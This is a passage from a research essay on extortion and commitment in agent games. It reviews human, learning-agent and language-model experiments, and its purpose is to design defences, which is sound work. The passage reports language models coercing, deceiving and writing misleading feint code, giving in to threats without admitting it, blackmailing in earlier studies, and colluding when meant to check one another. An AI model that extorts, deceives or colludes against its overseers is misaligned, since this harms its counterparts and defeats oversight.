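The protocol also depends on agents not committing outside it, but Alice can build her device without registering it. An agent that registers second might also refuse to withdraw, in the hope of frightening the first or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out a related problem with commitments that an agent will revoke if they clash with another's. If others can see that an agent will back down, they have a reason to demand more, so the agent may prefer commitments it can't revoke.

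### Revealing commitments at the same time

Another remedy is for each agent to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone check later that the text hasn't changed. Once both fingerprints are public, the agents reveal their programs together.

Simultaneous disclosure stops either of them from gaining by being faster, but it recreates the original program game with both of its equilibria. Bob also loses the chance to deter Alice by publishing first, because she has to decide without reading his policy. For him, simultaneous disclosure is better than letting Alice go first but worse than going first himself.

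Milder punishments can limit the damage when sealed commitments clash. In the 2025 blog post's example, two agents each demand a share of a pie before seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share its own demand leaves for the other, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. Each ends up with 47% if both demand 51%, but only 20% if both demand 60%, as in the Center's example.

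This defence may have a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, giving way to anyone who became immovable before learning that the exception existed. The exception would avoid some fights, and it can't encourage anyone who knows about it. But if enough agents add one, agents again benefit from becoming immovable early, before learning about others' exceptions, and the race to commit first resumes.

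### Refusing to reward early threats

If Alice made her threat binding to get ahead of Bob's policy, he could refuse, as he would with a stone. The difficulty, as with stones, is that some extortionists may already have bound themselves, and refusing to pay them won't undo that.

Reliable dates would let Bob treat the two groups differently. Suppose he will meet 100 would-be extortionists, of whom 95 will read his policy before binding themselves and five are already bound. If he pays everyone, he loses 100,000. If he refuses everyone, the 95 leave him alone and the five cost him 50,000. If he refuses only threats that became binding after he published his policy, the 95 still leave him alone, and he loses 5,000 by paying the other five.

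But this exemption gives the others a reason to bind themselves early too. If more than 50 do, Bob would have been better off refusing everyone, and if all 100 do, he loses as much as he would with no policy.

The exemption is therefore safest when Bob publishes his policy before many extortionists have a chance to act. A designer who builds many programs could announce in advance that all of them will refuse threats, so that the policy is public before any particular Bob exists. Alice would then have to bind herself before the designer's announcement.

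## Do people and learning algorithms resist extortioners once they recognise them?

Much of the evidence on how targets respond to extortion comes from games that the same players repeat many times. The players usually can't read each other's strategies, but they can learn something about them from past play. Refusing now might also get the target better terms later, which is a reason to refuse that Bob doesn't have.

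### Extortion in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players play the game over and over and see each other's move after every round. The usual payoffs are the ones given earlier, except that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 4. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix how the two average payoffs relate to each other, whatever the other player does. These are known as zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that equals zero in the proof. The extortionate ones enforce

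*X* − 1 = χ(*Y* − 1)

Here *X* is the extortioner's average payoff, *Y* is the other player's, and 1 is what each gets from mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. If χ is 2, the extortioner gains twice as much over mutual defection as the other player does.

A strategy called Extort-2 achieves this using only the outcome of the previous round. It cooperates with probability 8/9 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only Extort-2 did, and 1/3 if only the other player did. After mutual defection it always defects.

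Suppose the other player always cooperates, and let *c* be the share of rounds in which Extort-2 cooperates too. In the long run, *c* = (8/9)*c* + (1/3)(1 − *c*), so *c* is 3/4. Extort-2 gets 3 in three quarters of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.5. The cooperator gets 3 in three quarters of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 2.25. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.5 and 1.25, as the formula requires. The same ratio holds against other strategies:

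| The other player | Extort-2 earns | The other player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

A player who keeps adjusting to earn more will end up cooperating in every round, which suits the extortioner best. Press and Dyson concluded that only a player with a theory of mind, who thinks about what the extortioner is doing, can do better. Such a player can refuse to cooperate, as a responder might reject a low offer in the Ultimatum Game, and hope that the extortioner will settle for less.

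Extort-2's extortion is milder than Alice's. Bob would be better off if he had never met her, whereas Extort-2's victim still earns more than mutual defection would bring. Resisting Extort-2 also takes a smaller sacrifice relative to the loss it inflicts. A player who switches from always cooperating to always defecting loses 1.25 a round, while Extort-2 loses 2.5. When Bob refuses a committed Alice instead of paying, he loses 9,000 and she loses only 1,500. So even if people resist Extort-2, they might not resist Alice.

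### People punish extortion at their own expense

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them that they were playing a computer or how long the game would last. Some programs were extortionate, with an extortion factor of 3 or 1.5. Others were "generous": they rewarded cooperation just as strongly but were designed never to earn more than the other player.

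Students could earn the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced. The extortionate programs out-earned the students, but the students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

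This resistance cost the students money. Against a program with a factor of 3, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program about 2.9 cents.

It isn't clear that the students recognised the extortion. Hilbe and colleagues point out that it is hard to spot, because no single move gives it away. The students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who returned whatever they got would have punished an extortioner without identifying one. More than half did say afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

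Responding in kind is a good defence in a long repeated game, but it does not help Bob, who meets Alice only once and has nothing to withhold from her except the money she demands.

### When people give in

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few for people to learn that cooperating would earn them more, and that the students had resisted partly because they thought they might be playing a person. They repeated the experiment with 256 students, some playing 60 rounds and others 500. Only some knew that their opponent was a computer.

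When the students played 500 rounds and knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned an average of 2.94 a round and the generous ones 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Extortionate programs earned about the same as generous ones when students knew they faced a computer but played only 60 rounds, and less when students didn't know.

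Wang and colleagues think that people expect less fairness from a machine than from a person. Punishing a machine may also seem pointless if nothing suggests that it will change its behaviour. Either explanation is worrying for people facing extortionate software, since learning more about the opponent made the students give in more.

Human extortioners can be stubborn too. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play 49 rounds in 51 pairs. In some pairs, one student could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the other. In others, either student could win it, and the rest had no bonus.

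Cooperation was 55% without the bonus and 35% with it. Where only one student was eligible, ten of 18 won it. Their partners often defected, apparently to punish them, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game than the generous players in the group without a bonus, and came out ahead only because of the €10 bonus. Becks and Milinski caution that the extortioners' behaviour didn't fit Press and Dyson's definition exactly. The researchers also identified extortioners partly by who had earned more, so extortion may look more successful than it was for everyone who tried it.

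The bonus, like an audience for Alice, makes it worthwhile to ignore a refusal that would otherwise make extortion unprofitable.

Extortion also earns more when the target is in too weak a position to resist. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player in each group could replace another. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the other 16, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

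In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) studied a game in which several subgroups had to reach a shared target or risk losing their money. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less than their share and got the others to make up the difference. The game is closer to Bob's position, because anyone who refused to cover the shortfall risked losing their money.

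### When the target can see the strategy

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, let targets see how the other side behaved in general, which is closer to letting them read its code. In their game, a truster and a trustee choose at the same time whether to cooperate. The truster gains by cooperating as long as the trustee cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The trustee earns 4 if both cooperate, and more if only the truster does. A trustee can therefore extort by cooperating just often enough to keep the truster cooperating.

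Each trustee met a new truster every round. Some trusters saw only what the trustee had done in the previous round, and others saw how often the trustee had cooperated so far. In another version, the same players submitted their strategies as simple programs.

None of the 27 trustees who revealed only their last move averaged more than 4. Of the 29 trustees whose overall record was visible, 10 averaged more than 4 when they played round by round, and 17 did when they submitted programs.

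A truster who sees only the last move can't tell a trustee who cooperates 75% of the time from one who has just started to defect. If she forgives every defection, the trustee should always defect, but if she punishes every defection, a trustee who looks ahead should always cooperate. When she can see the trustee's cooperation rate, she can accept 75% and punish anything lower, which makes 75% a stable demand. Every truster who could see the rate was willing to tolerate some extortion, and about a fifth would accept a rate of only 25%.

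Here only the target could read the other side's policy, which is the arrangement that was worst for Bob. The trusters could not show in advance that they would refuse a rate of 75%. The experiment therefore supports the worry that transparency helps extortionists, but it doesn't test whether a visible refusal policy would have stopped them.

### Recognising extortion from a record of play

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, devised a statistical test for extortion that needs only a record of past moves. It works as follows:

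1. Count how often the player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This gives four probabilities.
2. Find the zero-determinant strategy of the extortionate form whose four probabilities come closest.
3. Measure the remaining distance, and read off the extortion factor of that closest strategy. A small distance and a factor above 1 are grounds for suspicion.

The test measures distance from the strict definition of extortion because real data can't be expected to match it exactly. In one match of 20 rounds, Extort-2 cooperated every time after mutual cooperation and only one time in five after it alone had cooperated, although its strategy sets those probabilities at 8/9 and 1/2. The strict definition would not have classed it as extortionate. With 2,000 rounds per match and 60 repeats of each match, the test estimated Extort-2's extortion factor at 1.998.

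Recognising an extortioner from play therefore takes time, and the extortioner keeps collecting while the target gathers data. If the target always cooperates, two of the four outcomes never occur, so the test has to use guesses for the missing probabilities. Bob would avoid both problems by reading Alice's code. Without it, he would need a record of how she had treated other people.

Knight and colleagues applied the test to a tournament of 204 strategies. The strategies that extorted everyone won most of their matches but scored badly, because they were often stuck in mutual defection. Extort-2 won 85% of its matches but finished 200th, averaging 1.82 points a round. The top strategy won only 23% of its matches but averaged 2.94.

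The best strategies, which automated training had tuned for high scores, extorted many of the low-ranked strategies and cooperated with one another. This shows that programs can learn to tell weak opponents from strong ones without being taught what extortion is. It does little to help agents that give in to extortion, because the strategies that were hardest to extort were themselves extorting the weak. In Alice and Bob's terms, they were more like Extortionist, which leaves refusers alone, than like Guard.

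### Strategies that make extortion backfire

One of these trained strategies, PSO Gambler (tuned by particle swarm optimisation), finished fourth although it remembers only the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after a round in which it alone defected. It cooperates about 52% of the time after a round in which it alone cooperated, and about 12% of the time after mutual defection.

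Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call strategies like this "unbending", because an extortioner that demands a larger share from them ends up with less. With the usual payoffs, the long-run averages are:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff against a player who always cooperates | Extortioner's payoff against PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fair split) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
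| 2 | 3.50 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.30 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will therefore move towards a fair split. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers has the same effect on a proposer who asks for too much. By resisting an extortioner whose factor is 2, PSO Gambler earns 1.50 instead of the 2.25 it would earn by always cooperating. If the extortioner never adjusts, PSO Gambler gains nothing from this sacrifice.

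Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner keeps a fixed strategy while the target adapts, and Chen and Fu assumed the reverse. In each case, the side that doesn't adapt gets its way. Alice and Bob face the same contest over who will ignore the other's code, and the mathematics of repeated games doesn't determine who wins it either.

Chen and Fu also found that an extortioner can end up with less than its opponent if a defector and a cooperator together earn less than two defectors do. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) simulated players on a grid in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* and found that the PSO Gambler strategy kept extortioners from dominating, however high their extortion factor.

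### How learning agents extort each other into cooperating

If both sides adapt, the outcome depends on how each learns. A naive learner changes its policy after each batch of games to improve its own score, and treats the other player as fixed. A learning-aware agent plans over a series of games and accounts for its effect on what the other player learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied what happens when these two kinds of agent meet in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

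A learning-aware agent learned to extort a naive learner with a policy much like Press and Dyson's, even when the agent began by always defecting. Constant defection only teaches the learner to defect, so the agent does better by rewarding some cooperation and keeping the larger share.

Meulemans and colleagues then took agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, and the agents moved towards cooperation. An extortionate policy gives the other side an incentive to cooperate more. Each agent created this incentive for the other and, because it was still learning, also responded to it. By contrast, two copies of Extort-2 that never learn end up defecting forever.

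Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, even when every agent began by defecting. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents an incentive to stop defecting, and other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to stop extorting. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Meulemans and colleagues explain that these agents could not watch anyone learn from one game to the next, so they did not see that a more rewarding policy could draw others into cooperating.

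They found the same pattern with neural networks that had to infer from play what kind of opponent they faced. They also tested a simplified version of the game CleanUp, in which two players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and each can "zap" the other to freeze it temporarily. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning. When trained in a mixed group, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and zapped less.

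An older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), is closer to reading code because it uses the other agent's internal parameters to predict that agent's next learning steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, both tried to extort and did badly.

This happens because each agent predicts how a naive learner would respond, starting from the other agent's current policy. The imagined learner resembles the real opponent over a few steps, but over many steps it gives in more easily than the real opponent would. Baron Chastity could make the same mistake if he assumed that the Countess would only react to his tactics, when in fact she was choosing a tactic of her own. The agents had access to each other's parameters but still made this error because of how they used them.

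### When agents learn within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues had to build the two kinds of agent separately. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a single kind of agent can play both roles. Their agents were neural networks that took the whole history of a 100-round game as input and could adapt during it, and training also changed them slowly from one game to the next.

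They broke the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent against a wide range of fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it was facing and to find the best response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its opponent is one that its opponent can steer.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, first within games and then in what they learned across games.
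4. They trained agents from the start in a mixed pool, half the time against one another and half the time against random fixed strategies. These agents learned to cooperate, with both of the training methods that Weis and colleagues tried.

The agents ended up defecting against each other when they trained only against another learner. The same thing happened when Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of the game whom it was facing, by giving it either a fixed opponent's exact strategy or a label saying that the opponent was another learner.

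That second result matters for code-reading. An agent that knows its opponent's identity does not need to work it out during the game, so training never gives it the adaptability that makes mutual extortion possible. It can also learn a separate policy for other learners, which starts from defection and has no incentive to move away from it. But the label gave the agents much less information than code would. It identified another learner without revealing what that learner would do, so the agents could not make their cooperation conditional on its policy, as the copy-matching program does.

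### What carries over to a single threat

Mutual extortion led to cooperation in these experiments because both agents preferred cooperation to mutual defection. In the original button game, by contrast, Alice would gain nothing by giving up her threats, and Bob has nothing to extort from her. The closest parallel would be two agents that each own a button and can threaten each other, which none of these experiments tested.

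One-shot extortion usually relies on a binding commitment instead of repeated pressure. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form in which the extortioner demands a fee and binds itself to reward another player for an action that hurts the target if the target declines. Hilbe's students might have hoped that refusing would teach their extortioner to ask for less, but refusing can't do that here because the terms are already fixed.

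Learning could still matter among the people who write the programs. Suppose Bob's designer releases a new version after every few encounters and copies whatever has lost the least money. Alice's designer can treat him as a naive learner by having her program threaten every version, even those that refuse to pay, and waiting for him to switch to one that pays.

Bob's designer could instead try to teach her designer by refusing until she gives up. But he loses far more from each refusal than she does, so he would do better to convince her from the start that his losses won't change the next version of Bob.

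## Can today's language-model agents read code and handle threats well enough?

Guard, the program that protected Bob from Extortionist, finds out how its opponent would treat PayBot, decides whether that amounts to a threat, and refuses if it does. A language model making Bob's decisions would have to do the same three jobs. Researchers have tested models on each job, but mostly one at a time and mostly in settings without extortion.

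### Reading a program

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models a task similar to the one in Guard's first line. They took 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. From the source code alone, a model had to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. This opponent has the same role as PayBot. The researchers then ran the programs to get the correct answers.

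They tested the programs in their original form, with telltale class names hidden, and with every name scrambled. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Model | Original | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
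| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently followed the logic of the code, since they scored only a few points lower without the names. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

Even 88% accuracy would be enough to deter extortion. Suppose Bob's model is right 88% of the time about both extortionists and honest agents, and he retaliates against everyone it flags. With the earlier figures, where an extortionist who escapes detection gains $1,000 and retaliation costs its victim $2,000, an extortionist expects to lose $1,640 and an honest agent $240. But if only one agent in ten is an extortionist, more than half of those he punishes will be honest.

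Bob wouldn't need a language model for programs this small, because he could run them. Reading helps most when a test run would mislead him, for example because a program recognises the dummy or threatens only now and then. The models were significantly less accurate on programs that use random numbers. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since a random program can cooperate for ten rounds in one run and defect in the next. The people who contributed to the library also had no reason to disguise what their programs do, whereas Alice's designer would.

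A model can back up its reading of code with a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal mathematics that Duclaux and colleagues used to establish how their programs behave. The work took about two months, and the proof checker Lean verified every step. The theorems settle all but two pairings of the eight main programs. Those two depend on an open question about the minimum length of a proof that a search fails. Bob could rely on a proof checked by Lean without trusting the model that found it. However, people chose the definitions and the statements to prove, and the programs were tiny.

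None of this works if Alice is a neural network that decides each case as it comes. Her policy would consist of millions of numbers that another agent can't usefully read, a problem that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* calls a "representational bottleneck". The paper instead has a language model write the policy as ordinary source code, which the other side's model can read.

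### Writing programs that answer other programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write such programs. Two agents, both using Kimi-K2, played ten rounds of an open-source game. In each round, each agent described a strategy in words, turned it into a Python program and submitted it. Each agent could see the other's previous program before writing, and its own program received the opponent's current code as input.

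The agents played two games, the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players on a grid collect coins of two colours, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

The cooperative agents mostly wrote code to guard against weaknesses that the other side might exploit, and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and were the only ones that often wrote feints, code that seemed mainly meant to mislead its reader. One deceptive agent's program listed its possible moves in the Coin Game, simulated the opponent's reply to each, and picked the best. But the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents,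 and exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled what would happen if successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one.

In the first round, many of the programs analysed the opponent's code while running, but this fell sharply afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules that respond to the opponent's past moves. They still reacted to each other's programs, but they did so between rounds, when the model rewrote its own program. A model acting as judge classed only 9.9% of their later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program.

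An encounter with Alice might end before Bob's model can rewrite anything. A program that no longer reads its opponent can't work like Guard, although it can still refuse everybody.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a language model also rewrites its own program to do better against the opponent's code, which it treats as fixed. It uses scores from play and tests that catch programming errors. This method solved several coordination games and a foraging task that requires agents to work together. In the button game, it would make Bob easy to extort, because the best program against an Alice who threatens everybody is one that pays.

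### Recognising a threat and following a rule

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* is the closest test of the other two jobs. It aimed to give a model a surrogate goal (preventing the threatener from burning its own money) and to make the model react to threats against that goal exactly as it would to real threats.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally costly surrogate. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory and threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener might promise to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas.

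They compared four methods:

1. A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered real ones.
3. A three-step scaffold, a short program that calls the model several times, first asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, a second call translated it into the corresponding real threat. A third call, which saw nothing about surrogate goals, decided whether to give in.
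4. The last method used the same scaffold, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that generation, such as Claude 3 Opus. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one. Fine-tuning matched the original rates most closely, the three-step scaffold was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so the scaffold produced usable answers in only 55 of that model's 101 scenarios.

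The scaffold did best overall because it had the fewest side effects. The test for side effects used 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Some used the word "threat" in another sense, such as a bush fire threatening a house full of cash. The scaffold changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, the single prompt by a little over 5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The single prompt's effect rose to more than 10% when models had to answer without reasoning first. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

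The scaffold has this advantage because it separates detecting a surrogate threat from deciding how to respond. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model that makes the decision receives the original question unchanged. If it finds one, that model receives only an ordinary threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that the harm isn't real.

Bob's designer could use a similar scaffold for a refusal policy. One call to the model would detect threats, and a line of ordinary code would then refuse them. Alice could read that line and see that no argument would change it. The detector would be the weak point, because Alice could reword her demand until the model no longer classified it as a threat. The 101 scenarios don't test this because their threateners never adapt.

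Models had trouble telling pointless threats from real ones even when no adversary was trying to fool them. In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to both at the same rate. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contains few pointless threats, so a model assumes that the threatener has some reason to expect the threat to work. Other models seemed inclined never to give in. The researchers rewrote the instructions to correct the first problem and to get more varied responses, so their results don't show how often models give in by default.

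### Models threatening other models

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models put pressure on one another directly in *Inter-Agent Influence*. In one setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one agent to get its preferred slot by coercion and gave it tools to harm the other side.

The coercive agent got the slot it wanted in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it was told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the runs ended with no meeting at all, a share that may be a little high because these negotiations had a shorter time limit than the others. The agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no deal. Coercion therefore earned about 0.54 on average, hardly more than the 0.5 from accepting a compromise every time.

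The average covers large differences between targets. Across 18 pairings of models, coercion helped the threatener in nine and hurt it in seven. Most of the breakdowns happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. In the negotiations generally, it tended to offer a compromise that the other agent rejected. This looks more like Armstrong's brinkmanship than Alice's button, since much of the damage came from an agent holding out for better terms. Lying worked better than threatening. Agents told to deceive got their slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of those negotiations broke down.

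Smith and colleagues also tested target agents that had to approve or reject another agent's request. Coercion raised the approval rate less than persuasion or deception did. When the targets rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it had no bearing on their decision. So recent models can often recognise an open threat and set it aside. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to stating a refusal policy, adding in 13% of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

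It is harder to tell why targets gave way. Nearly all of the 943 approvals after a threat came in the target's first reply or after the threatener had also argued its case. No target gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have convinced the targets, or may have let them give in to the threat without admitting it. If the second explanation is right, Bob's model could claim to ignore threats and still pay, and Alice would learn more from its past payments than from what it says.

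Models also differ in their willingness to threaten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run of the approval settings when told to coerce. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 17 of 2,221 runs across all settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four of 2,240. Because the threateners were following instructions, these figures don't show how often models would choose extortion on their own. But Smith and colleagues mention earlier work in which models used blackmail in hypothetical company settings and made and carried out threats in war games.

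Recognising what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a good response either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language-model negotiators often worked out their partner's preferences early and accurately, but rarely used them to trade one concession for another. Opening offers and a habit of accommodating the other side influenced the result more. Requiring the agents to plan explicit packages of offers and requests didn't close the gap. This is another reason to put the refusal in ordinary code, since a model might correctly identify Alice's break-even point and still concede too much.

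### Does seeing more of the other agent change what models do?

Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation rose sharply as transparency increased in a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight fixed programs. The game included no language models and gave players no way to extort each other. The researchers expect the same effect in advanced language models but haven't tested it.

They also regard the effect as a danger. In their motivating example, the cooperating agents are AI systems that collude when they should be checking one another. Controlling what agents can learn about each other might prevent this, but it would also hide Bob's refusal policy from Alice.

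Experiments with real language models have used a cruder kind of transparency. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

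In their written reasoning, many models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Others, including GPT 5.4 mini, tended to assume that the other player chose independently, and concluded that defecting was better whatever the other player did.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they cooperated more consistently, but they systematically rated the other model as very similar. A target that trusts an opponent because it seems similar could therefore be doing so without good reason.

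Similarity is also less useful against extortion. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have the same options, so each can hope that the other will mirror its choice. In extortion, Alice chooses whether to threaten and Bob chooses whether to pay, so neither can mirror the other's choice. They could still reason about which policy they would both want if each might end up in either role, but Kundu and colleagues didn't test models on that.

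Other work on agents in these games also focuses on cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four families of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, including mediation, across six models and four social dilemmas. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) concerns cooperation under mutual transparency.

### What nobody seems to have tested

No test found so far lets a language model read a threatener's code or instructions and then measures whether it gives in. Nor does any show a target's refusal policy to a model set up to extort that target and measure whether the extorter holds back. The whole defence depends on that restraint. The nearest evidence comes from Smith and colleagues, but their targets could state a refusal only after the pressure had begun.

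A direct test could use the button game. One model would play Alice and another Bob, and Alice would take a real loss if she carried out a threat. The experimenters would vary whether each model could read the other's instructions, and whether Bob's refusal was a sentence in his prompt or a rule in a scaffold around the model. They would count the threats, the payments and the threats carried out.

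If Bob's visible policy of refusing threats deterred Alice, she would threaten him less often when she could read his instructions than when she could not.
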